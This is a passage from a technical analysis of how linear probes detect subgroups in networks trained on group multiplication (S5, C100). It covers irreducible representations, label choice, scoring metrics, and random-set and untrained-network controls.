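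D5 has a component in the sign block, but no probe can separate it. Suppose one did, and replace the score of each g with the average score over its left coset of D5. The averaged score would still separate D5. But D5 moves each object to every position equally often, so averaging removes the standard irrep and leaves only a constant and a multiple of the sign. The averaged score is therefore the same for all 60 even permutations, only 10 of which are in D5, so it cannot separate D5. Up to renaming the objects, F20 is the only proper subgroup of S5 with no component in either the sign or the standard block.

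On average, a random set of 60 permutations has only 17/119, or about 14%, of its variation in these two blocks (own arithmetic), compared with 100% for A5. A probe may still separate some random sets, since 17 directions give it some freedom to fit arbitrary labels, but A5 should be substantially easier to separate.

The clusters that Chughtai and colleagues saw in their S5 network are consistent with this. In a two-dimensional plot of the input embeddings, the permutations grouped into cosets of a subgroup of order 12, and the output weights formed two clusters, the cosets of A5. S5 has two kinds of subgroup of order 12, and the sign and standard irreps are enough to separate either (own working). The order-10 clusters that Power and colleagues found in their S5 network suggest that it also contained a five-dimensional irrep. These plots are only loose evidence, because Chughtai and colleagues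 found that the subgroup changed from run to run and noted that the plotting method is partly random.

### Could missing irreps explain the variation between runs?

Networks trained on the same group don't always learn the same irreps. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 feed-forward networks on S5 that differed only in their random seeds. Most learned two irreps, typically the sign and standard irreps, but some learned more, and none learned the six-dimensional irrep. They also trained four feed-forward networks and four transformers on each of several groups. In five of these groups, a one-dimensional irrep with values +1 and −1 separates a subgroup of index 2 from the rest of the group. Below is my own count of the runs in which this irrep appears.

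| Group | Subgroup | Feed-forward networks with the ±1 irrep | Transformers with the ±1 irrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| C118 | even numbers | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| D59 | rotations | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| D61 | rotations | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| S5 | A5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| S6 | A6 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

A network could be just as accurate without the irrep that separates the subgroup. One transformer learned S6 with a single five-dimensional irrep and reached a test loss of about 0.000002. A linear probe on its embeddings should fail to separate A6, although a probe on its hidden layer might partly succeed.

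This may explain why some of the networks that Kvinge and colleagues studied multiplied accurately even though the subgroup probe did little better than guessing. Nobody has tested this explanation, but those networks may have learned irreps that are sufficient for multiplication and don't include the one needed to separate the subgroup.

The explanation is most plausible for the even numbers in a cyclic group, where the necessary frequency is often missing and may be hard to obtain as a harmonic. In C118, for example, frequency 59 is not a low multiple of any other frequency (own deduction). The explanation is less convincing for A5, the subgroup for which Kvinge and colleagues reported the variation. All eight of the S5 networks in the table learned the sign. Chughtai and colleagues also found that smaller S5 networks learned it early even when they never generalized, so we'd expect to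 find A5 in fast and slow learners alike. Chughtai and colleagues saw some small networks discard the sign late in training to make room for a larger irrep, but this would make A5 harder to find after long training, and Kvinge and colleagues saw the reverse.

The transformers that Kvinge and colleagues used were deeper and wider, were trained on twice as much of the table and had much weaker weight decay, so they may have learned different irreps. One could test this directly by projecting each network's embeddings onto the irrep blocks and checking whether A5 is separable in exactly those networks that contain the sign irrep. One could also probe repeatedly during training. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed, A5 should become easy to separate near epoch 250, while the subgroup of permutations that fix one object should not become easy to separate until near epoch 50,000.

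### Theorems on which irreps training selects

Two mathematical results describe which irreps to expect, though both concern simplified networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with random starting weights, each hidden unit converges with probability one to a single non-trivial irrep, together with its complex conjugate if that is a different irrep. Within the irrep's block of d² functions, the coefficient matrix of each of the unit's weight vectors also converges to rank one, the simplest possible pattern.

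The theorem applies to any finite group, but only for a network that has one hidden layer and squares its weighted sums instead of applying ReLU. The network trains on the whole multiplication table, so the theorem doesn't cover grokking or generalization. The researchers keep each unit's weight vectors at a fixed length and the network's outputs close to zero, which lets them replace the loss with a simpler approximation. They also idealise training as gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps.

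The irrep a unit learns depends on its starting weights. In experiments on S4, He and colleagues found that units learned higher-dimensional irreps more often, even though smaller irreps can reach a higher value of the quantity that training maximises. They attribute this to initialisation, because a random weight vector usually has a larger component in a larger irrep. Few units should then learn the sign, which is one-dimensional. A network can still contain the sign when few units carry it, as in the S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues, where 7 of the 126 active units are sign units.

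For commutative groups, He and colleagues also proved that a unit is equally likely to end up choosing any non-trivial irrep, as long as none of these irreps is its own complex conjugate. This condition excludes C100 because frequency 50, which is needed to separate the even numbers, is its own conjugate. In a separate experiment on a group isomorphic to C30, some units did choose the corresponding frequency. Units trained on C100 could therefore choose frequency 50 too, but the theorem doesn't give the probability.

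In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied which networks have the largest margin for a given size of weights. The margin is the right answer's score minus that of the best wrong answer, and training with very weak regularization tends towards solutions that maximize it. For one-hidden-layer networks with squared activations and a particular measure of weight size, they proved that each unit in a maximum-margin solution uses a single irrep and that every non-trivial irrep appears in at least one unit. The proof's conditions hold for S5 if the network has at least 1,190 hidden units (calculated here from their formula).

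With the product label, a network of this kind should show no gap between a subgroup H and a random set R. In the maximum-margin solution, every wrong answer gets the same score, so the sum of the output scores over R is higher by a fixed amount exactly when ab lies in R. The outputs are weighted sums of the hidden activations, so a linear probe can compute this sum for any set, subgroup or not (own deduction). H and R would therefore both be perfectly separable. A subgroup has an algebraic advantage only when a network has kept some irreps and dropped others.

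The S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues learned only two of the six non-trivial irreps. It had 128 hidden units, far fewer than the theorem requires, and used ReLU and ordinary weight decay. Chughtai and colleagues also suggest that their architecture, which applies two weight matrices in a row before the ReLU, favours solutions with few irreps. When Morwani and colleagues trained their own networks on S5 with squared activations and the matching form of regularization, the margin approached the theoretical maximum and each unit's weights ended up in a single irrep. The pattern was less strict in their ReLU networks for modular addition, where one frequency accounted for about 90% of the squared size of a typical unit's input weights.

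## Choosing the label, the layer and the score

The irreps that a network has learned limit what a linear probe can find, but the result also depends on which label the probe predicts, which activations it reads and how the researcher scores it. With the pair label for A5, a probe that always predicts "no" is 75% accurate. A probe that uses only the product ab can reach 83% on a fairer score, even though ab doesn't determine whether a or b is even.

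### What each label tests

The simplest label describes a single element g and is 1 if g lies in H and 0 otherwise. The probe predicts it from the embedding of g, before the network multiplies anything. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a label of this kind on language models. Fu, Zhou and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 to predict each number's remainder after division by T. They split the numbers into ten parts and score each part with a probe fitted to the other nine. This precaution matters even more for small groups such as S5, which provides only 120 examples. A good score shows that the network stores members of H differently from other elements, but not that the difference remains after the network combines two elements.

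Kvinge and colleagues used the pair label, which tests whether a linear probe can still recover information about the two inputs from a layer. The network no longer needs this information once it has computed the product.

The product label is the coset that contains ab. A probe for this label tests whether a layer arranges the answers by coset, so it is the closest of the three labels to the network's training task. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) claims that the networks it studies for S5 and S6 multiply using cosets, and the product label is a natural first check on that claim. If H is not normal, the researcher has to choose between left and right cosets, and the probe's result may depend on the choice.

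For A5, the product label is whether the product ab is even or odd. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) probed for parity in transformers trained to multiply sequences of up to 100 permutations. In some of these networks, a linear probe could identify the product in the late layers but couldn't read its parity in any layer, because the standard irrep distinguishes all 120 permutations without containing the sign. A network can therefore encode the product and still fail the test for A5, even with the label closest to its task.

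### How often the answer is "yes"

The three labels are not equally common. If H has index k, a random element is in H with probability 1/k, and two independent random elements are both in H with probability 1/k². Their product is also in H with probability 1/k, because every element of G is the product of exactly |G| pairs. The table gives these probabilities for A5, which has index 2, and for the multiples of 5 in C100, which have index 5 (own arithmetic).

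| Label is 1 when | Share of 1s for A5 | Accuracy of always "no" | Share of 1s for the multiples of 5 | Accuracy of always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g lies in H | 50% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| a and b both lie in H | 25% | 75% | 4% | 96% |
| ab lies in H | 50% | 50% | 20% | 80% |

A random set R of the same size has the same base rates, so the random-set control keeps the comparison fair, but the scores are still hard to interpret. For the multiples of 5, only 400 of the 10,000 pairs have pair label 1, so a useless probe scores just four percentage points below a perfect one. A probe with 97% accuracy might find only 100 of those 400 pairs. If the same probe scored 96% on R, a reader could easily dismiss the one-point gap as noise.

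### How the product gives away the pair label

A less obvious problem with the pair label is that a probe can rule out every pair whose product lies outside H without separate information about a or b. This is because a subgroup is closed, so if a and b lie in H, their product does too.

Suppose that a late layer keeps only the product, in a form that lets a probe tell whether ab lies in H. The probe answers "yes" whenever it does. It then finds every pair with label 1, but also wrongly accepts some pairs with label 0. The share of label-0 pairs that it accepts is

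(1/k − 1/k²) / (1 − 1/k²) = 1/(k + 1).

Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on the 1s and its accuracy on the 0s. For this probe it equals 1 − 1/(2(k + 1)), which is 83% at index 2 and 92% at index 5 (own working). The probe's plain accuracy is 75% at index 2 and 84% at index 5, no better than always answering "no".

The random-set control doesn't catch this leak. R is not closed, so the product of two of its members can land almost anywhere in the group. For random sets of 50 elements in C100, even a probe that could make any use of the product would average only about 54% balanced accuracy, compared with 83% for the even numbers (own estimate). The gap would be nearly 30 points, although the activations contain nothing about whether a or b is even. Such a gap is still evidence that the layer separates products in H from other products, but it isn't evidence that the layer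 represents whether the inputs are in H.

This matters for the 2026 experiment because Kvinge and colleagues don't say whether they balanced the two labels. If the labels were unbalanced, a layer that held only the product could not have produced a gap in plain accuracy at index 2. If they used equal numbers of 1s and 0s, plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and the leak could account for much of the gap. The leak would also make the gap larger in later layers, where they found it clearest.

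Closure can affect plain accuracy too. Suppose a layer holds the exact parity of ab and a weak signal that gives the parity of a correctly 70% of the time. A probe can answer "no" when the product is odd and use the weak signal when it is even, which gives 85% accuracy. Now suppose membership of a in R is also readable 70% of the time. The product is almost no help here, and b lies in R only half the time even when a seems to. The best answer is therefore always "no", which gives 75% accuracy. Closure creates this ten-point gap even though membership of a is equally readable in both cases (own arithmetic).

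One remedy is to fit and score the probe only on pairs whose product lies in H. If ab and a both lie in H, then so does b, so each of these pairs has either both elements in H or neither. For each product in H, exactly 1/k of the pairs that give it have label 1. Knowing the product therefore doesn't help predict the label, and a probe that reads only the product scores 50% balanced accuracy. The control needs a matching restriction. At index 2, the researcher can use the pairs with both elements in R or neither in R, which gives the same number of pairs and the same even split between labels (own working).

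A simpler remedy is to probe the factors separately, with one probe for whether a lies in H and another for whether b does. Over the whole table, every product arises from exactly |H| pairs in which a lies in H. The same holds for R, so the product gives no information about either label and the control needs no adjustment. Separate labels also raise the share of 1s from 1/k² to 1/k. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) also uses separate targets, fitting a different linear regression for each of three quantities in a modular-sum task at each of 93 places in a network. Separate probes for a, b and ab should be the default, with the pair label kept mainly for comparison with Kvinge and colleagues.

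### Which activations to read

The same score can mean different things in different parts of a network. At the one-hot input of a feed-forward network, a probe for either factor's membership in any set already scores 100%. At the equals-sign position of a transformer, balanced accuracy starts at 50% for every label, because attention has not yet brought in any information about the pair.

In a feed-forward network, the factor probes can only get worse from there, so a fall on both H and R would not be surprising. A fall on R alone would be more interesting, because the network would be losing each element's identity but keeping its coset. The fall may not be steady, because ReLU can supply a missing irrep.

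The product label should behave in the opposite way. Logistic regression on the one-hot input learns nothing about the parity of ab, because half of the products are even whatever a is, and the same is true for b, so the best weights are all zero. A hand-picked boundary could still reach 75% accuracy by answering "even" only when both inputs are even (own working). Accuracy clearly above 75% means that the network has begun to combine the parities of a and b. Alain and Bengio found that the classes a network is trained to predict became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. The product label groups those classes into cosets, so we might expect a similar rise, but the networks without readable parity show that it isn't guaranteed.

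At a transformer's equals sign, the factor probes' scores should rise after the first attention layer, but this points to the subgroup only if the score rises more for H than for R. A later fall would mean that the network is discarding information about the factors or storing it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probes at the other two positions are also useful. In a decoder-only transformer, the position of a never receives information about b, so a probe there tests what the network does with a single element (own deduction).

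The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed shows how much the layer matters. Its embeddings represent a and b separately, while its hidden layer represents a, b and ab. In the hidden units that carry the sign, the signs of a, b and ab each account for a third of the variance. In the units for the standard irrep, the matrices of a and b account for 39.6% and 37.1%, and the matrix of ab for only 11.3%. Yet the network uses only the part for ab, and when Chughtai and colleagues removed the rest, the loss didn't change. So a probe on the hidden layer could easily use information that the network doesn't use to detect whether a is even.

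The output scores of the same network depend almost entirely on the product. For the pair label of A5, balanced accuracy should therefore fall from 100% at the hidden layer to about 83% at the output, while for a random set it should end close to 50% (own deduction). Someone who saw only the output layer might conclude that the network had retained information about which inputs were even. Separate probes for a and b would prevent this mistake, because both would fall to about 50% there.

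Li and colleagues predicted how probe accuracy should change with depth for several algorithms. If a network multiplied its sequence one permutation at a time, the share of products that a probe can identify would rise linearly with depth. If it multiplied neighbouring permutations and then combined the results, that share would double with each layer. If it also computed parity by a separate shortcut, a probe could read parity within a fixed number of layers, well before the full product.

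They found the second and third patterns. In networks with the shortcut, a probe could read parity from the earlier intermediate layers. In the others, it could read parity only at the last layer or not at all. Runs that differed only in the order of the training data could end up with different patterns. When a network multiplies just two elements, there is no sequence over which the share could double, but parity might still be readable from early layers in some networks and only from late layers in others. Li and colleagues warn that a network using an algorithm must match the curve it predicts, but a match doesn't prove that the network uses that algorithm.

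A researcher should probe every layer and plot H and R together. Reporting only the layer with the largest gap would favour lucky results, unless the researcher chooses that layer on separate data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) probes language models layer by layer for concepts such as intention, at the position where the model is about to give its answer. Here, that position is the equals sign. A researcher who plans to change activations in a later intervention should probe those same activations.

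### Which score to report

Plain accuracy rewards a probe for giving the commoner answer. Three alternatives try to correct for this. Balanced accuracy gives the 1s and the 0s equal weight, and always answering "no" scores 50%. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the threshold and looks only at the ranking. *An empirical evaluation of imbalanced data strategies* (2018) defines it as the share of all combinations of one 1 and one 0 in which the 1 gets the higher score. An AUC of 100% therefore means that some threshold separates the two labels perfectly. Cohen's kappa is

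(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

where chance is the accuracy expected from random answers with the same mix of "yes" and "no" as the probe's own. The table compares these scores on the pair label for a probe that always answers "no" and one that answers "yes" whenever ab lies in H (own arithmetic).

| Index of H | Probe's answer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
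| 2 | always "no" | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | "yes" if ab lies in H | 75% | 83% | 83% | 0.50 |
| 5 | always "no" | 96% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | "yes" if ab lies in H | 84% | 92% | 92% | 0.29 |

All three alternatives show when a probe always gives the same answer, but none of them removes the leak. Kappa falls from 0.50 to 0.29 from one subgroup to the other, although the probe follows the same rule in both, so it's a poor way to compare subgroups of different index. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that kappa can rank a worse classifier above a better one on unbalanced data.

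Fu and colleagues still had a good reason to use kappa. Their remainder classes are equal in size, so kappa is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect probe, whatever the number of classes. The cosets of a subgroup are also equal in size, so kappa works well for a probe that predicts which coset contains ab, and it lets us compare a subgroup with two cosets to one with five. The objection applies when the classes are unequal in size, as with the pair label.

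In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) prefer the MCC, which is the correlation between the true and predicted labels. They note that a classifier can have a balanced accuracy of 90% and an MCC of only 0.2, because most of its "yes" answers are wrong. This is a serious fault in a medical test, but it matters less in a subgroup probe, which measures what the activations contain, because nobody has to act on the probe's "yes" answers.

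The MCC also depends on how common the 1s are. A probe that is right on 90% of the 1s and 90% of the 0s has an MCC of 0.76 on the pair label at index 2 and 0.46 at index 5 (own arithmetic). Chicco and colleagues advise ignoring scores that depend on the share of 1s when that share is arbitrary. Here the index of H and the choice of label determine the share, regardless of how well the network represents H. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) also shows that as the 1s become very rare, the threshold that maximises the MCC or kappa can grow without limit, so the best-scoring classifier hardly ever predicts a 1.

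AUC avoids this problem. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated classifiers of fixed quality on data in which 1%, 10% or 50% of the examples were 1s. The typical AUC was the same at all three proportions. The area under the precision-recall curve, a popular alternative for rare classes, changed drastically, and they found no simple correction for it.

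A probe with a badly placed threshold can have a high AUC but a low balanced accuracy. In the multiples-of-5 example, with a layer that holds only the product, ordinary logistic regression gives a probability of about 20% to pairs whose product lies in H and close to 0 to the rest. Both are below 50%, so the probe always predicts "no", and its balanced accuracy is 50% even though its AUC is 92%. At index 2 the higher probability is almost exactly 50%, so whether balanced accuracy comes out near 50% or 83% depends on sampling noise (own deduction). Giving the rarer label more weight during fitting, so that both labels count equally, fixes this. Yu and colleagues do this, and report balanced accuracy with 50% as chance.

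The most useful main result for a subgroup probe is therefore the AUC on held-out pairs, reported separately for H and R at every layer. Balanced accuracy from a probe with equally weighted labels is a good second score because it measures how well a single boundary works. The researcher should also publish the four counts of right and wrong "yes" and "no" answers. Chicco and colleagues note that no single score contains as much information as these counts, and a reader can use them to calculate any of the other scores except AUC.

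## Ruling out separation that needs no algebra

A subgroup probe can reach a perfect AUC for reasons unrelated to subgroups. A probe that succeeds for such reasons should also succeed where algebra cannot help it, such as on a random set of elements or in an untrained network. Each control below tests for this.

### The input already identifies the elements

As with the hand-written probe for S3, a linear probe on a feed-forward network's one-hot input can compute the pair label for any set R of group elements, using weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. The squared weights add up to 2|R|, so a penalty on large weights doesn't favour a subgroup over a random set of the same size (own working).

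If a hidden layer still identifies a and b, the probe can use the same method to separate members from non-members without algebra. The random-set control tests for this.

A more direct check is to see how well a classifier does without the network. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) looks for signs in a language model's activations that test questions leaked into its training data. He requires both a control with random labels and the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. Yu and colleagues similarly fit a classifier to short strings of characters from the text alone.

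For groups, the equivalent baseline is a probe on the one-hot input. With the pair label, this probe is perfect, so a probe on a hidden layer cannot do better, and only the comparison between H and R is informative. With the product label, logistic regression on the input scores at chance for both H and R. If a probe on a hidden layer scores clearly better, the improvement must come from the network, though not necessarily from its training.

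### Spare dimensions

A linear probe can separate any set if the activations have enough dimensions. A line can split three corners of a square in all eight possible ways, but it can split four corners in only 14 of 16. The other two splits put opposite corners together, so frequency 25 alone does not separate even numbers from odd ones.

Thomas Cover found the general formula in 1965. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, restate his function-counting theorem. For N points in D dimensions, the number of splits that a flat boundary through the origin can make is

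C(N, D) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D−1)].

The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that every subset of up to D points is linearly independent. A probe's boundary need not pass through the origin, so we add a coordinate that equals 1 for every point, which gives D = d + 1 for d-dimensional activations.

The table applies the formula to the 120 elements of S5 (own arithmetic).

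| Dimensions of the activations | Share of all splits that a probe can make |
|---|---|
| 17, enough for the sign and standard irreps | about 3 in 10^16 |
| 42, enough for these and one five-dimensional irrep | about 9 in 10,000 |
| 59 | exactly half |
| 119 or more | all |

The last row applies to a layer with 1,000 units if the 120 points are affinely independent, that is, if they span 119 dimensions, the maximum for 120 points. A perfect probe on A5 would then be unsurprising, because every other set of 60 permutations would be separable too. But with 17 dimensions, as in the embeddings that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed, chance is not a credible explanation. Even if every split that a linear probe can make had 60 elements on each side, a probe could separate at most 4 in 10^15 of the sets of 60 (own arithmetic).

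These shares are upper bounds because irreps place the elements in symmetric patterns, not in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei prove that departing from general position can only reduce the number of possible splits. The count also covers pair labels. If a probe separates the pair label of R perfectly, then with b fixed at any member of R, the same boundary separates the elements a in R from the rest (own deduction).

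Cover's theorem counts only perfect splits, and a probe can do better than chance without one. In 17 dimensions, a least-squares probe for a random set of 60 of the 120 permutations should correctly classify about 66% of the elements it was fitted on (own estimate). For more than 95% of such sets, even the best boundary gets at least 10 of the 120 wrong (own working from Cover's count). So we should expect scores on R above 50% when the probe is fitted on every element, even if it can't separate R perfectly.

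The relevant dimension is the number of directions the activations occupy, not the number of units in the layer. The activations of a 1,000-unit layer may occupy only 17 directions. Applying a ReLU to a 17-dimensional embedding can produce activations that occupy many more, but they may vary so little along some of the new directions that a regularized probe can't use them. Researchers should therefore report the layer's width and how the variance is distributed across directions.

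Häberle and Bölcskei also ask whether a successful split determines the label of a new point. When the dimension is large and there are fewer than twice as many points as dimensions, both labels almost always remain possible for the new point. A perfect fit to 120 elements in 1,000 dimensions therefore almost never determines the label of an element the probe hasn't seen, which is one reason to hold out whole elements.

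### Control tasks and the probe's own capacity

Probes of language models raise a similar problem. A probe that predicts a word's part of speech might read it from the activations, or it might identify the word and use a memorised label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to measure the difference. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

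They tested this on ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones, which is a good argument for preferring linear probes.

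The random-set control applies the same idea to groups, with elements in place of words and the pairs containing an element in place of a word's occurrences in sentences. Each element is labeled by whether it belongs to the random set R, and it keeps that label in every pair. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the subgroup minus its accuracy on R.

Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers also resembles the 2026 result. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe had an accuracy of 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first layer, but a higher selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify individual words more easily in the first layer. Kvinge and colleagues similarly attribute the larger gap in later layers to the fading influence of the input encoding.

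Hewitt and Liang made probes more selective by constraining them with weight decay, smaller training sets or low-rank weight matrices. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during fitting, did not reliably help. A subgroup probe has only one list of weights, so its rank is already 1, and the remaining options are weight decay and less training data.

Fitting the probe to fewer pairs should work well for groups. Sixty random pairs from S5 contain only about 76 of the 120 permutations (own arithmetic). A probe fitted to these pairs can't have memorised the other permutations, but it may still classify them correctly if the layer separates even from odd permutations along one strong direction. If H needs far fewer pairs than R to reach the same score, the probe is probably not memorising elements.

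A probe can score high and still fail this kind of control. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe for the colours of objects in one language model scored 0.824 on the real labels but 0.882 on the control labels. The apparent successes in all six models tested failed the same check. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) also reports negative selectivity for two measures of sentence structure, because a linear probe could identify words more easily than structure.

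A subgroup can have a negative gap too. At frequency 1 in C100, a probe separates even from odd numbers with only 51% accuracy, while the best line for a random set of 50 elements averages about 62% on the elements used to fit it (own working).

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to using selectivity to judge a probe. Its probing method scored 74.48% on a control task with random part-of-speech labels, although other tests suggested that the method had little capacity to learn a task by itself. The paper argues that the activations contain the identity of each word, so one can't attribute the whole control score to the probe.

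The objection is sound, but it has little effect on the comparison between H and R, since both probes read the same activations. It does mean we need both scores as well as the gap, because the gap is zero whether H and R both score 100% or both score at chance. If both score 100%, the layer still identifies the elements, and the test can't show whether it represents H specially. If both score at chance, a linear probe can't pick out either set.

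### Why shuffled labels are not a fair match

Many researchers use a simpler control, shuffling the labels among the examples. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Response Wide Shut?* for probes on models that process images and text, and call it a control task. For a subgroup probe on S5, it would mean shuffling the labels across the 14,400 pairs.

After the shuffle, no rule connects a and b to the label. A probe may memorise the pairs used to fit it, but it will score at chance on new ones, whatever the activations contain. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) found this in image-generating models, where a probe could fit random targets on its training set but stayed at the baseline on held-out data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across sequences in several tasks, including multiplication in S3. For S3, the average control accuracies were between 0.1747 and 0.1788, around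 a baseline of 0.1771, while the lowest accuracy of a probe fitted to the true labels was 0.9383.

Shuffling the labels is a useful test of the scoring procedure. If a probe trained on shuffled labels scores above chance on held-out pairs, its training and test data probably haven't been kept apart. But the test doesn't distinguish a subgroup from any other set. For example, {e, r, s} is not a subgroup of S3, yet a probe on the one-hot input predicts its pair label correctly every time, while a probe trained on shuffled labels scores at chance, so the set passes with the largest possible gap.

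A random set of elements R matches the subgroup H much more closely than shuffled labels do. The label still depends on whether a and b belong to a fixed set, the share of 1s is the same, and a probe can still succeed by looking up elements. H differs from R only in its algebra. A shuffle almost never produces labels that come from a set of elements, because there are about 10^35 sets of 60 permutations in S5 but about 10^3500 ways to distribute the pair labels (own arithmetic).

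Labels can also be shuffled only within groups of states. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from different positions in a language model's chain of reasoning and uses two controls. The first gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probe distinguishes between them. Selectivity against this shuffle was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on, with means of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models.

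We suggest adapting this by shuffling pair labels only among pairs with the same product. Each product would keep the same number of pairs labeled 1, so a probe that uses only the product would have the same balanced accuracy before and after the shuffle (about 83% at index 2). A higher score on the real labels would show that the layer also contains information about a and b. This would detect the leak from closure, which the random-set control misses.

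The random set must be drawn at random. In a related control, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) analyzed a network using the wrong group's waves, but for some groups the order in which the researchers had listed the elements made the "wrong" group almost right. A similar mistake is easy to make with S5, where the first 24 permutations in dictionary order all leave the first object in place and so form a subgroup (own example). In very small groups, even a random draw can produce a coset by chance. Two of the 20 three-element sets in S3 are the cosets of {e, r, r²}.

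One random set is also not enough, because the control score is an estimate. When Braun recalculated a similar baseline with different random splits, it varied more than the test had allowed for. Including that variation raised the p-value of the only nominally significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A subgroup study should draw many random sets and include their spread in the uncertainty of the gap.

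### What an untrained network should show

An architecture might make some sets easier to separate before training. For the pair label and one-hot inputs, a symmetry argument shows that it can't favour subgroups (own derivation). Standard initialisation draws the input weights for every element independently from the same distribution, so renaming the elements doesn't change the distribution of the weights. A suitable renaming can turn H into any other set of |H| elements. So if we also choose the probe's training pairs at random, its score on H has the same distribution as its score on R, and the expected gap is zero at every layer.

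We can see this in a very wide first layer with ReLU and normally distributed weights. The dot product of the activations for two pairs depends only on how many elements the pairs share in the same position, so it doesn't depend on the group's multiplication. Relative to the dot product of a pair with itself, it is 0.61 if they share one element and 0.32 if they share none (our calculation).

The scores may still be high, because attention at the equals sign in an untrained transformer roughly averages its inputs from the three tokens. With 120 elements and a width of 1,000, a linear probe should be able to recover from this average how many of a and b lie in any given set (own deduction). H and R should then both score close to 100% after the first attention layer. If so, the S5 transformers in which Kvinge and colleagues could barely detect A5 had either lost information that random weights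 would have passed on, or encoded it in a form the probe could not read.

A single untrained network can show a gap by chance. If a researcher compares H with 99 random sets, H will score highest in about 1% of untrained networks. But if the average gap over many untrained networks is clearly different from zero, there is a mistake, such as R being the wrong size or the input encoding something about the elements. Plots of probe score over training, like those of Kvinge and colleagues, include this check if they start before the first training step.

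The argument fails when inputs aren't interchangeable. Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's character-based word embeddings. The probe's accuracy was 96.3%, almost the same as on ELMo's second layer, and its selectivity was 20.6 points. The words' spelling may already have given the probe clues to their parts of speech.

The argument doesn't cover the product label either. If we list the even permutations first, this label divides the multiplication table into large blocks for A5, while a random set gives a scattered pattern. Renaming the inputs can't turn one pattern into the other. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* found that untrained networks already scored well above random noise on a measure of group structure, and that they scored higher with the right group's waves than with the wrong one's. The researchers averaged the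 activations over all pairs with the same answer before measuring, and they suspect that this averaging creates some of the structure. For product labels, one should therefore measure the gap in untrained networks rather than assume it is zero.

Another control is to train networks on a table of random answers. Standard training methods treat all elements alike, so the expected gap for the pair label stays zero throughout training (own deduction). If networks trained on the real table develop a gap and these networks don't, the cause is the group's structure rather than training in general.

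### Cosets without a subgroup

A probe that passes all these tests may still have found something other than a subgroup. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* concludes that its networks break S5 and S6 into cosets, so we need to check whether H is easier to separate than its other cosets.

There is little reason to expect a linear probe to separate a subgroup H but not its coset gH. Multiplying every element of H by g turns the indicator function of H into that of gH, which lies in the same irrep blocks. If a layer contains those blocks in full, a probe can separate gH whenever one can separate H (own derivation).

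When a subgroup has index 2, a probe can't distinguish detecting the subgroup from detecting its other coset. A probe for odd permutations is the probe for A5 with the sign of every weight reversed, and it has the same AUC. This applies to four of the five subgroups that Kvinge and colleagues name. A positive result for these shows that the network divides the group into two halves, but not that the half containing the identity has a special role.

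The multiplication table keeps its form if we rename every first element a as ga, every second element b as bk, and every product x as gxk, because (ga)(bk) = g(ab)k. A feed-forward network has separate weights for first elements, second elements and answers, so all these renamings are equally probable at the start of training and remain so. Averaged over runs, a probe for whether a lies in the subgroup H must therefore score the same as a probe for whether a lies in the coset gH (own derivation).

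The same symmetry makes the expected accuracy equal for every pair in the table. For the feed-forward networks, this explains why Kvinge and colleagues saw accuracy on the identity and on subgroups track overall accuracy. On average, neither could have risen earlier than overall accuracy, whatever the networks had learned.

Transformers usually use the same embedding for an element in either position, which rules out most of these renamings when the group isn't commutative. In a transformer trained on S5, a probe could therefore separate a subgroup better or worse than its other cosets. A5 is an exception because its only other coset is its complement, so separating one also separates the other. In C100, adding the same number to both elements is still a symmetry, so a probe should separate the multiples of 5 no better on average than the numbers with remainder 2 when divided by 5. Results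 can differ in a single run. If a layer contained only the cosine at frequency 20, a probe could separate the multiples of 5 but not the numbers with remainder 1, which have the same cosine as those with remainder 4 (own example).

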